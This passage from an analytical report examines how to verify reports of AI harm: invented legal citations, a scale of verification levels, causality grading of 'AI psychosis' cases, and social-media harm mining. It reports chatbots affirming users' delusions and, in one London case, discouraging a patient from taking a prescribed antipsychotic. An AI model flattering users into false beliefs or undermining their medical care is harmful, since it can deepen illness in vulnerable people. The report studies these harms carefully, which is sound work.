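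The strict panel most often confirmed errors that anyone could look up. It confirmed 32.2% of suspected errors in doses and measurements but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, because a reviewer has to decide whether a missing fact belonged in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Whether a complaint about text under the wrong heading was confirmed depended almost entirely on the standard used. In the 115 notes, the strict panel confirmed 4.3% of these complaints and the lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%.

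If a hospital says it has "confirmed" a third of its doctors' complaints, readers learn little unless it also publishes the instructions it gave its reviewers. The problem is worse for unprompted complaints, such as the comments California physicians typed into their AI scribe's app, because each writer uses their own standard.

### Invented court cases

A report that an AI invented a legal citation is usually easy to check, even for a reader who doesn't know who sent it, because the reader can look up whether the case exists. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The brief was public, and anyone could search for the cases. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing this from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit.

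Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has used these public records to build a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, so most are not failures by professionals.

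New cases have been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better AI models. That is plausible, but lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or judges may have tired of writing about the problem. The database counts decisions that mention invented material, so it misses invented material that the court and the other side overlooked.

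Some legal errors take longer to check than others. Charlotin's database separates invented cases from false quotations and from real cases that a filing misrepresents. A search exposes an invented case in seconds, but checking a quotation means opening the judgment. To decide whether a filing misrepresents a case, a lawyer has to read and interpret the case, and another lawyer may disagree.

Even for invented cases, the public record seldom proves that an AI was responsible. Charlotin normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. Of the 50 most recent entries in a May 2026 copy of Charlotin's list, 42 list the AI tool only as "Implied", four list it as unidentified, and four name one or more products. One lawyer said viruses and malware on his computer were to blame. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list for the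 UK, which reached 100 cases in October. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected and confirmed cases together.

A careful record can still mislead, as a Nebraska murder appeal shows. In State v. Smith, decided on 4 December 2026, the state's supreme court found two fictitious citations in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and couldn't explain how they got there, but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not decide where the citations came from. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), a tracker run by the firm Axis Intelligence listed the case as an AI incident, although its published rules exclude false citations of unknown origin. The entry reported the lawyer's denial accurately. Her denial doesn't prove that no AI was involved, so the correct label was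 "unknown".

### A scale for practitioner reports

Instead of calling a report "verified" or "unverified", a database or regulator could record how far the checking has got.

| Level | What a checker has established | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Unverified post | Nothing beyond the account itself | The supposed food-delivery engineer |
| 1. Identified reporter | The reporter holds the stated job and was in a position to see the event | Sakata's twelve patients |
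| 2. Documented event | Someone other than the reporter has examined a record from the time, but the AI's role or the error is still in doubt | The fictitious citations in State v. Smith |
| 3. Attributed error | The record ties the output to a particular system and date, and an independent reviewer has found it wrong under a published standard | A wrong dose in the audit of three scribes |
| 4. Independently reproduced failure | Other people have produced the same failure from the reporter's instructions, on the same version where possible | A file-deleting command that strangers have repeated on test machines |

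A report can skip levels. An anonymous programmer's report can go straight from level 0 to level 4 if it includes an instruction that others can repeat, while a well-known psychiatrist's report may stay at level 1 for years because patients have not agreed to release their transcripts. Reports of delusions that develop during chatbot use will rarely get past level 3, because it would be unethical to try to reproduce them in another vulnerable person. A programmer's report that stays at level 1 deserves more suspicion than a psychiatrist's, because the log and the instruction are usually easy to share.

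A report's level should determine what action it can justify. Level 1 is enough for a regulator to ask a developer to search its logs, but a public warning that names a product as faulty should normally wait for level 3. The entry should also give the version tested, or the test date if the version is unknown, because a failure that strangers reproduced in June may have disappeared by December.

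## Deciding whether the AI caused the harm: delusions after chatbot use

A saved conversation can prove that a chatbot endorsed a patient's delusion, but the patient might have become ill without the chatbot. Drug-safety assessors face the same difficulty when someone develops symptoms after taking a medicine. They consider whether the timing fits, whether the symptoms eased when the patient stopped the drug and returned when the patient restarted it, what else could have caused them, and whether there is a plausible way the drug could cause them.

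### Grading a single case

The World Health Organization's WHO-UMC scale turns the answers into a grade. *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* explains three of the grades. The drug is an "unlikely" cause if the timing makes a link improbable. If the timing is reasonable, the drug is a "possible" cause when a disease or another drug could also explain the reaction, and a "probable" cause when nothing else explains it. A higher grade, "certain", also requires a plausible recovery after stopping the drug and, if necessary, a return of the reaction after restarting it.

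The Naranjo scale, which researchers in Canada introduced in 1981, uses points instead. An assessor answers ten questions and adds up the scores. The drug is rated a definite cause at 9 points or more, a probable cause at 5 to 8, a possible cause at 1 to 4 and a doubtful cause at 0 or less. The assessor adds two points if the reaction began after the patient took the drug, two if it returned when the patient restarted the drug and two if no other cause is likely to explain it.

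The effects of stopping and restarting use are hard to interpret when the suspected cause is a chatbot. Doctors who admit a psychotic patient may give antipsychotic drugs, restore sleep, stop stimulants and limit phone use in the same few days. If the patient recovers, any of these could be the reason. Assessors cannot ethically restart the conversations to see whether the delusions return, so they depend on patients who go back to the chatbot by choice.

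### Anecdotes that settle the question

Some single cases can show that a product caused an injury without relying on timing. Aronson and Hauben describe four types of drug reaction in which physical evidence links the injury to the product so closely that no further study is needed. They compare the first type to catching a suspect red-handed and the last to finding the suspect's fingerprints all over the scene. Three of the four types have a fairly close AI equivalent.

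| What makes the case definitive | Example with a medicine | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The injury contains the drug | A urinary stone made mostly of the drug triamterene | A log containing the command that deleted the files |
| The site or pattern of the injury points to the drug | A mouth ulcer where aspirin touched the skin | None |
| A test reproduces the damage | A skin test with the drug and ultraviolet light | Strangers get the same deletion from the same instruction |
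| The infecting organism matches the one in the product | An infection from a contaminated batch | A fake citation that matches a saved chatbot answer |

A delusion comes closest to the last type, because a patient may repeat a chatbot's phrases word for word. But Aronson and Hauben warn that if a stone contains only a little triamterene, the drug may have settled on a stone that was already forming. A chatbot's words could likewise become part of a delusion that was already developing.

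One case of psychosis might meet the standard. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a report on the 26-year-old woman treated at UCSF, cites another patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. Bromide is toxic and a blood test can detect it, so a laboratory could establish the chemical cause. Investigators would then need the conversation log to confirm that the chatbot suggested taking it. Even a definitive case can't establish how often such harm occurs, and Aronson and Hauben agree that measuring the risk takes separate studies.

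### From a guess to twelve patients

The idea that chatbots might contribute to delusions came before any known case. In a 2023 editorial in Schizophrenia Bulletin, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard argued that the unsettling experience of talking to something that seems alive but is known to be a machine might bring on psychosis in people prone to it. He illustrated the risk with imagined patients, such as one who believed a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot (Dolan, 2025, *ChatGPT psychosis?*). In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard later described the concern as "merely based on speculation".

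The editorial offered only a plausible mechanism. It prompted users, relatives and journalists to email Østergaard about very long conversations in which odd ideas had become firm beliefs. The emails were the first sign that real people fitted his description, but many of the writers presumably knew his theory, so their accounts were hardly an independent test of it. Monthly views of the editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, as news coverage grew and soon after an update had made GPT-4o more flattering. Østergaard responded by asking for verified case reports, interviews with the people affected, and experiments that varied how readily a chatbot agreed with its users.

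Keith Sakata's report of twelve hospitalized patients added a doctor's diagnosis. His evidence was also better than his short post suggested. Star Tribune's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* reports that most of the patients told him about their AI use themselves and showed him conversations on their phones or, in one case, on paper. Relatives of the others said the patients had used AI to develop a deeply held theory before losing touch with reality. These accounts are some evidence that the AI use came first, though a family may not notice an illness until long after it has begun.

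Sakata lists drug use, trauma, lack of sleep, fever and schizophrenia as triggers or causes of psychosis. Without each patient's history, outsiders can't tell how many of the twelve also had one of these. According to Futurism, he told WIRED that AI had "played a significant role" in the cases, a judgement another doctor might not share. Joseph Pierre, a professor of psychiatry at the same university, had seen only "a handful" of cases, according to UCSF.

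On 26 January 2026, the New York Times published "How bad are A.I. delusions? We asked people treating them", an article by Jennifer Valentino-DeVries and Kashmir Hill on more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. After it, one doctor's diagnostic habits could no longer explain the phenomenon. But such articles tend to attract clinicians who have something to report. A psychiatrist quoted in the University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* had heard of such patients but treated none. Most psychiatrists should expect the same if the Vanderbilt figure of one case in about 7,700 mental health patients is even roughly right.

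### How many cases coincidence would produce

Some people will have a first psychotic episode while using a chatbot even if chatbots are harmless. The expected number is:

coincidental cases per year = users × yearly incidence × share of users who use it intensively

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. Estimates of the incidence of first-episode psychosis vary by place and definition, but 25 per 100,000 people a year is a reasonable round figure. Before considering how intensively people use it, that gives:

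800,000,000 × 25/100,000 = 200,000 people a year

At an incidence of 50 per 100,000, the figure would be 400,000. If 1% of users have long, immersive conversations (an invented share), the lower incidence implies 2,000 coincidental cases a year among them. The Human Line Project, which collects accounts of people whose beliefs spiralled during chatbot use, had recorded almost 300 cases by the time of *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). A collection of that size would be unsurprising even if chatbots had no effect. The calculation probably understates the number of coincidental cases, because it assumes heavy users are at average risk. Loneliness and insomnia can accompany the start of an illness, and they can also keep someone talking to a chatbot all night.

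The same approach works for a single hospital. Suppose Sakata's twelve came from 200 patients with psychosis. If 6% of people of the same age and background were using chatbots intensively, he would have expected to see twelve by coincidence. If only 1% were, he would have expected two, and the chance of seeing twelve or more would be about one in a million. Nobody has published the number of patients with psychosis he saw or the rate of intensive chatbot use among comparable people, so we can't tell whether his count is higher than coincidence would produce.

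A real effect is also easy to miss when so many people develop psychosis anyway. If ChatGPT raised the incidence of psychosis among its users by 5%, it would cause 10,000 extra cases a year, but ordinary yearly variation could hide the increase in any one health service.

The conversations themselves are important evidence, because chance can explain why someone was using a chatbot when she fell ill but not what the chatbot wrote to her.

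### What the transcripts show

Pierre and colleagues describe their patient Ms. A, a medical professional who had worked with language models and understood how they function but had never used a chatbot. She had a history of depression and anxiety, and was taking an antidepressant and 40 mg a day of methylphenidate, a stimulant for ADHD. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she started using GPT-4o. Among other things, she wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find.

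During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot more details about her brother and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him and that a full copy of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging in real life. When she became more convinced, it told her she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital, agitated and delusional. She recovered fully with antipsychotic treatment and went home after seven days.

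The log shows that Ms. A arrived with the idea that her brother might have left an AI behind, and that she pushed the chatbot towards fantasy. The chatbot made the idea seem achievable by supplying details, and sane by reassuring her. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped form her delusions, rather than being a passive object of them as a television might be.

Three months later the delusions returned, and this time she believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. Her return to the chatbot was not a clean restart test, because other things had changed too. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant, and she had slept little because of air travel. She was also now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". According to Pierre and colleagues, the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement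 from the chatbot, which suggests that the medication changes and lack of sleep might have been enough on their own.

The Naranjo scale, applied here to Ms. A for illustration, leaves room for two readings.

| Question | Yes / no | Cautious assessor | Generous assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had conclusive reports already appeared? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the illness follow the exposure? | +2 / −1 | +2 | +2 |
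| Did it improve after she stopped? | +1 / 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return after she restarted? | +2 / −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Could other causes explain it? | −1 / +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the illness? | +1 / 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | 2, possible | 5, probable |

The other four questions, about placebos, blood levels, dose and earlier reactions, each score zero. The cautious assessor treats the effects of stopping and restarting chatbot use as unknown because so much else changed, while the generous one counts both. On the WHO-UMC scale, the chatbot rates no higher than a "possible" cause because Ms. A had other risk factors.

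Drugs are a much stronger rival explanation in a London case. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who became manic after taking psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours over six nights. In his transcript, ChatGPT sensibly advised him to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but it also affirmed his grand ideas and played down the possibility that he was manic, even after he had gone to hospital. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

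The chatbot may have harmed him in a different way, by interfering with his treatment. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug. This suggests that the advice caused his refusal. But he stopped taking olanzapine again in a private hospital, after his care plan had restricted his use of chatbots, so he might have refused it the first time even without ChatGPT's advice.

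*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes the strongest published candidate for a chatbot causing illness in a healthy person. A Danish student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then for personal advice. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from US tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

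An assessor could reasonably grade this case "probable", since there is no obvious other cause. But bipolar disorder often begins in early adulthood, sometimes in people with no family history, and a person can be well for much longer than seven months between episodes. Writing a thesis can also bring stress and late nights. Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the view that chatbots "can lead to development of severe delusions", which is fair as long as it isn't taken as proof.

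Physical illness can also make it harder to decide whether a chatbot caused the harm. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, beginning three months before she came to hospital. Some replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But for a week she had had cold symptoms, confusion that came and went, and no sleep at all, and she arrived with a slight fever. Doctors would have to consider an infection or another physical illness even if she had never used a chatbot.

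All four cases involve mania or symptoms resembling it. Manic people sleep less, talk more and start ambitious projects, so a sudden increase in chatbot use may be an early symptom. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, one of the UCSF psychiatrists who treated and wrote about Ms. A, compares this to a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, where the showers don't cause the mania. The Danish student's case fits this explanation less well, since he started using ChatGPT for an ordinary reason and his beliefs developed over weeks. In other patients, dated chat logs and sleep records could show whether heavy use came before the first symptoms.

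### Searching records instead of waiting for reports

Østergaard and two colleagues searched the psychiatric records of 53,974 patients in central Denmark for notes from September 2022 to June 2025 that contained "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or any of 20 misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Notes on 38 of these patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use, most often delusions (11 patients). The notes also described 32 patients using chatbots in seemingly helpful ways, such as for company or to learn about their condition.

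These clinicians wrote the notes for ordinary care, and the search period ended two months before Sakata's post, so the cases are harder to attribute to his publicity than the accounts journalists collected later. Still, a note that links a chatbot to a delusion records a clinician's impression. Nobody routinely asked the patients about chatbots, and the researchers stress that they cannot know what would have happened if the patients had not used them. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that notes about potentially harmful use increased over time, but chatbot use was growing too.

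The researchers' caution is missing from the study's entry in the OECD monitor, an incident database. According to the entry's machine-written explanation, chatbot use "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides".

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), the Vanderbilt study, sorted cases by the part the chatbot seemed to play. The team searched for AI-related words in the records of patients with a psychotic disorder, and two researchers read the notes. Of the 28 patients they classified as having AI psychosis, 18 had symptoms that the chatbot had amplified by validating distorted ideas. In six, the AI itself became the focus of the delusion. Only three were "catalyst" cases, in which a chatbot brings on new symptoms in someone previously healthy.

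Prior illness is therefore a serious alternative explanation for most of the 28 cases. Twenty-five of the patients had already taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, even though 17 were in their first psychotic episode. Bergson and colleagues suggest that the high share of first episodes may mean people are most susceptible early in the illness. It may also reflect how doctors take histories, because they are more likely to ask a new patient about the weeks before the illness than to ask one they have treated for ten years. The study also did not compare chatbot users with non-users, so it can't show whether chatbots raise the risk of psychosis.

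OpenAI has data on far more people than any hospital does. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin convert this to 560,000 people a week. They note that OpenAI's estimate comes from an automated analysis that had not been peer reviewed.

The estimate shows that many people in trouble may be talking to ChatGPT, but not why they are in trouble. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3% of the world's population, so a service with 800 million users probably has many seriously ill people using it every week. Classification errors could also account for much of the total. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors alone would come to about 0.05% of users.

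Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's, but the two figures measure such different things that neither a match nor a gap between them would show which was right. Bergson's is the share of mental health patients with a documented case over more than three years. OpenAI's is the share of users with possible signs in a single week, and most of those users may never have seen a psychiatrist.

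### Testing the mechanism

Experiments can isolate parts of the proposed mechanism. For the theory to hold, chatbots must endorse delusional ideas, this endorsement must strengthen people's beliefs, and the stronger beliefs must be able to turn into illness.

There is good evidence that chatbots can endorse delusions. In tests summarised by Psychiatric News, researchers sent ChatGPT prompts that someone with psychosis might write, along with control prompts, and rated how appropriate the answers were. For the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for the psychotic prompts as for the control prompts. For GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version, they were nine times as high. The tests included no patients, so they don't show how the answers affect the people who read them.

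Agreement from an AI system can affect how confident people are in their beliefs. In an online experiment, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule while talking to an AI system. A popular chatbot's normal behaviour made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer, much as evidence chosen to confirm their guess did.

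A simple calculation shows how even a careful reasoner could go astray. Suppose a woman gives her idea a 1% chance of being true, and believes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Each time it agrees, she doubles the odds:

1/99 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 10.3

After ten agreements, odds of 10.3 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 91%. But if the chatbot would have agreed with anything she said, its answers were no evidence at all, and she should have stayed at 1%. She did the arithmetic correctly, and her only mistake was trusting the chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* develops a more general model in which users who reason perfectly can still spiral into false beliefs. Such a model shows that the mechanism is possible, but doesn't show that it is what happened to Ms. A.

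Real conversations contain signs that users and chatbots influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat logs in which 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. It compares a model in which user and chatbot influenced each other with one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. The two-way model fitted far better, with a test statistic of 2,988, when about 16 would have been significant at the 0.1% level.

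The result is this strong partly because there were close to 400,000 messages. The logs also came only from conversations in which delusions had developed, so they leave out people who received the same flattery without becoming delusional. And a better fit does not establish causation, since something outside the conversation, such as a third night without sleep, could have changed what the user wrote next.

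None of this work examines how a stronger belief becomes an illness. Most people who become overconfident about a rule in an experiment, or about a business idea, don't need psychiatric care. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a provisional mechanism in which a user's existing vulnerability and way of using the chatbot combine with its flattery and errors to produce delusions. Surveys alone are unlikely to settle whether this is correct. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) measured psychosis risk and AI use at the same time, so any link between them could run in either direction.

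A case-control study would be more informative. Researchers could ask 200 patients in their first episode of psychosis, and 200 similar people without it, how much they used chatbots in the months before the patients' first symptoms. If 20 patients and ten others had used them intensively, the odds ratio would be (20/180) / (10/190), or about 2.1. The confidence interval would run from just under 1 to about 4.6, so the researchers would need several hundred more people in each group. Saved chat logs would be more reliable than participants' memories.

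### Is "AI psychosis" a misleading name?

Several people who take the problem seriously dislike the term "AI psychosis." Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because the more common term implies a direct cause that nobody has established. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he says this isn't certain. His term also leaves open whether the chatbot brought on an inevitable episode sooner or made it more severe. The word "psychosis" is also imprecise. Shah and Morrin point out that their patient, like many of those in press reports, had delusions and disturbed sleep but no hallucinations.

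Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, question whether these delusions are new. People with psychosis have long built their delusions out of books, films, music and new technology. A man who would once have believed that the radio was sending him messages may now believe that ChatGPT is, so the presence of a current technology in a delusion is little evidence of what caused it. Pierre and colleagues raise the same possibility, and add that the media coverage might partly be a moral panic.

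The usual reply to comparisons with delusions about radio is that a chatbot answers its user. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin accepts that today's delusions follow old themes, such as revelation, a divine machine or romantic attachment, but argues that a responsive chatbot shapes and reinforces them. The London transcript supports him, since ChatGPT not only appeared in the patient's delusions but also gave him branding advice for spreading his message. Carlbring and Andersson also say that chatbots may reinforce psychotic thinking by agreeing too much, so they disagree with Morrin mainly about how new the danger is.

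Reviews of the research are more cautious than most headlines. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots with simulated users. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. That conclusion is right by the standard of a drug trial, but it is too strict to guide a psychiatrist treating a manic patient whose chatbot is telling him he is well. A plausible mechanism and a transcript are reason enough for her to suggest that he take a break from the chatbot.

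### Which of the early claims have held up

Later evidence has confirmed the clinicians' simplest claim, that chatbots endorse delusions and that some people become seriously ill during intense conversations with them. Ms. A's log and the London transcript document both, and the tests of ChatGPT show that the endorsement was not limited to a few conversations.

The evidence on causation supports Sakata's later wording better than his original post. Chatbots probably sometimes worsen delusions in people who are already ill or vulnerable, since the transcripts, the 18 amplified cases at Vanderbilt and the experiments all fit that explanation. There is much less evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people, and it comes mainly from the Danish student and three patients in Nashville whose notes two researchers had to interpret.

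Sakata's twelve patients can't show how common such cases are, and neither can the later figures. The hospital searches depend on what clinicians wrote down, and OpenAI's estimate counts signs of illness whatever their cause. There may have been a "wave" in 2025, as some said, but nobody has separated a rise in illness from the growth in chatbot use and in doctors' awareness of the problem.

The evidence supports comparing products only on how they behave. GPT-5 Auto did better than the free version of ChatGPT in the prompt tests, and Ms. A found GPT-5 harder to manipulate than GPT-4o. The London patient wrote that a different language model, given the same prompt, suggested speaking to a doctor or another health professional. ChatGPT was named in 15 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, but it was also the most popular chatbot.

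## Searching forums and social media at scale

Doctors and regulators can investigate only a few reports closely, while software can search millions of posts. Some researchers hope that the number of posts will make up for how little each one proves.

More posts add much evidence only if they are independent. Suppose each post about a harm multiplies the odds that the harm is real by 1.2, an invented figure. Twenty posts by people who knew nothing of each other's cases would multiply the odds by 1.2²⁰, or about 38. If all twenty people were repeating the same television story, their posts together would multiply the odds by only about 1.2. More posts also can't correct a mistake that most of the writers share, such as blaming a chatbot for an illness that had already begun.

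### The WEB-RADR test

Drug-safety researchers tested the idea thoroughly in WEB-RADR, a European project that ran from 2014 to 2017. For the main study, *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (2018), Caster, Dietrich and colleagues collected Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs, written between March 2012 and March 2015. They used software to identify the drugs and symptoms mentioned in them.

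The researchers then checked whether the posts pointed to drug reactions that experts already accepted as signals. They used two reference sets: 200 validated safety signals and 62 changes the FDA had made to drug labels. They had 4.3 million posts for the drugs in the first set and 2.0 million for those in the second. They applied simple counts and measures of disproportionality to each collection of posts and to reports from the same years in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of suspected drug reactions.

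They scored each method by its "area under the curve", the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, 200 validated signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Area under the curve, 62 label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
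| Validated signals detected early, at best | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Label changes detected early, at best | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

The 31 early detections make the method look better than it is. A method that ranks real links no higher than false ones will flag both about equally often, so some of its hits will come early by luck. VigiBase was clearly better, but it still failed to detect two-thirds of the validated signals before the experts did.

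The project did find possible uses for social media in narrower areas. WEB-RADR's *IMI1 Final Project Report* lists skin discomfort, drug tolerance and elevated mood as "hot spots" where posts might help. Posts about the last two could help track drug misuse. Caster and colleagues also thought posts might help with medicines taken during pregnancy, which the usual sources cover poorly.

WEB-RADR also built a phone app that let patients and health professionals report suspected reactions to regulators in Britain, the Netherlands and Croatia. The app's reports were slightly less complete than conventional ones but of similar clinical quality, and some contributed to validated signals. The app's short reporting form was more useful for finding signals than millions of social media posts written for other purposes.

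### Ten known harms and six false ones

An earlier study, *Evaluation of Facebook and Twitter Monitoring to Detect Safety Signals* (Pierce, Bouri and colleagues, 2017), searched for particular harms instead of scanning for anything unusual. It covered ten product harms that the FDA had recently identified. It also included, as negative controls, six drug-reaction pairs with no known link, which a good method should not flag.

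The search began with 935,246 posts that mentioned the products. Software removed spam and duplicates, and identified 98,252 posts that resembled reports of a reaction. After three months of manual checking, 13 posts remained. A medical officer at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre graded these on the WHO-UMC scale and rated the product at least a "possible" cause in six. None of the 13 concerned a negative control.

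The six posts covered only two of the ten harms. Four were about vasculitis, inflammation of the blood vessels, in people taking the heart drug dronedarone. One patient described a rash on both palms, with dots like small blood blisters, after almost six weeks on the drug. The first of the four posts appeared in December 2010, 16 months before the FDA identified the signal, but the FDA had received its first report five months before the post.

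The other two posts were about a Banana Boat sunscreen spray that could catch fire on the skin. This time the first Facebook post, on 1 June 2012, came 18 days before the FDA's first report. A local television station covered the story on 3 June, and there were 163 posts within about a week. Most of them were probably about a single man who caught fire at a barbecue. Counting each post as independent evidence worth a factor of 1.2 would wrongly multiply the odds by several trillion.

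Many posts also lacked the detail an assessor needs. One person wrote of being "severely allergic" to the antipsychotic ziprasidone and going to hospital eight hours after a dose. The medical officer couldn't tell whether this was the reaction the FDA had identified. If a doctor had sent that sentence to a regulator, staff could have asked for the hospital record, but researchers reading an old tweet usually can't.

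### Why some studies are more favourable

*The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Golder, O'Connor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 60 studies, published since 2017, that compared social media with another source of drug-safety data. Most of the studies recommended using social media as a supplement, and the review found it useful for noticing unexpected reactions and for noticing some reactions sooner. This is compatible with the WEB-RADR result, which is evidence against relying on social media for broad screening. But the reviewed studies differ in ways that affect their results.

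Pierce and colleagues found more posts on Twitter, but more detailed ones in Facebook's open patient groups. Drug review sites have their own biases. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared posts on the site AskaPatient with FDA reports. For pain linked to the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, 2.5% of the posts described a serious event, compared with 38.2% of the FDA reports. A site like this may be good for learning about everyday side effects but poor for dangerous ones.

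WEB-RADR's results also depended on its software, which mainly matched words in posts against a dictionary. Golder and colleagues call this method extremely basic even for its time. The project doubled the share of reactions it recognised by adding phrases from old VigiBase reports to the dictionary. Today's language models can recognise without a dictionary that someone who looks "like a lobster" has red skin. WEB-RADR's results may therefore underestimate what a search could find now, although no model can recover a diagnosis that the writer left out.

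The choice of known harms also affects the result. Looking for ten harms that the FDA has already described is easier than finding real ones among every possible combination of drug and symptom. WEB-RADR's 200 signals came from drug companies' monitoring, which relies heavily on spontaneous reports, so the comparison probably favoured VigiBase. The list may have left out harms that only patients had noticed.

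Even the favourable studies say little about practitioners, because the review by Golder and colleagues excluded reports by health professionals.

### How Google researchers searched Reddit

More recently, in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit posts for AI harms on a similar scale. All of them worked at Google during the research, and they used Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, at every stage.

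They began by labelling 124 posts by hand and using them to write an instruction telling the model how to recognise a post about AI harm. They tried it on a sample of posts from all active subreddits (Reddit's forums) and chose the 1,000 subreddits with the largest share of harm posts. After refining the instruction with another 310 labelled posts, they applied it to 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model flagged about 575,000, or 10%.

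The model then summarised each flagged post in two or three sentences and recorded details such as who was affected. It extracted 1.6 million short phrases, such as "API token leaks", from the summaries and merged similar ones until 43,000 remained. The researchers gave it the 20,000 most common and asked it to organise them, which produced 12 categories of harm with 47 subcategories. The model assigned every flagged post to one or more of them. The analysis cost about $3,500 in computing, or roughly 60 cents per thousand posts.

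Rowe and colleagues defined harm broadly enough to include distress about something that hasn't happened. One user had deleted a chatbot's record of conversations about intrusive thoughts and was "terrified" that it would leak. The post is in a subcategory about exposed personal data, but while the distress is real, it isn't evidence of a leak. Anyone using the dataset to find signals would have to separate fears from events.

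### How good the filter was

To test the filter, two researchers checked 100 posts, half of which it had flagged. Of the flagged posts they checked, 70% were about AI harm (a precision of 0.70). At that rate, some 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't belong in the dataset. The filter caught 97% of the harm posts in the sample (a recall of 0.97).

The recall figure is misleading because the filter flagged half of the test sample but only a tenth of all posts. The researchers found 35 true harm posts among the 50 it had flagged and one among the 50 it had rejected. Applying those rates to the full collection gives:

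harm posts found: 0.70 × 575,000 ≈ 402,000

harm posts missed: 0.02 × 5,180,000 ≈ 104,000

recall: 402,000 / (402,000 + 104,000) ≈ 80%

Even the 80% recall estimate is uncertain, because it depends on a single harm post found in a sample of 50 rejected posts. The true share of harm posts among the rejected ones could plausibly be as high as 11%, which would put recall at only about 40%.

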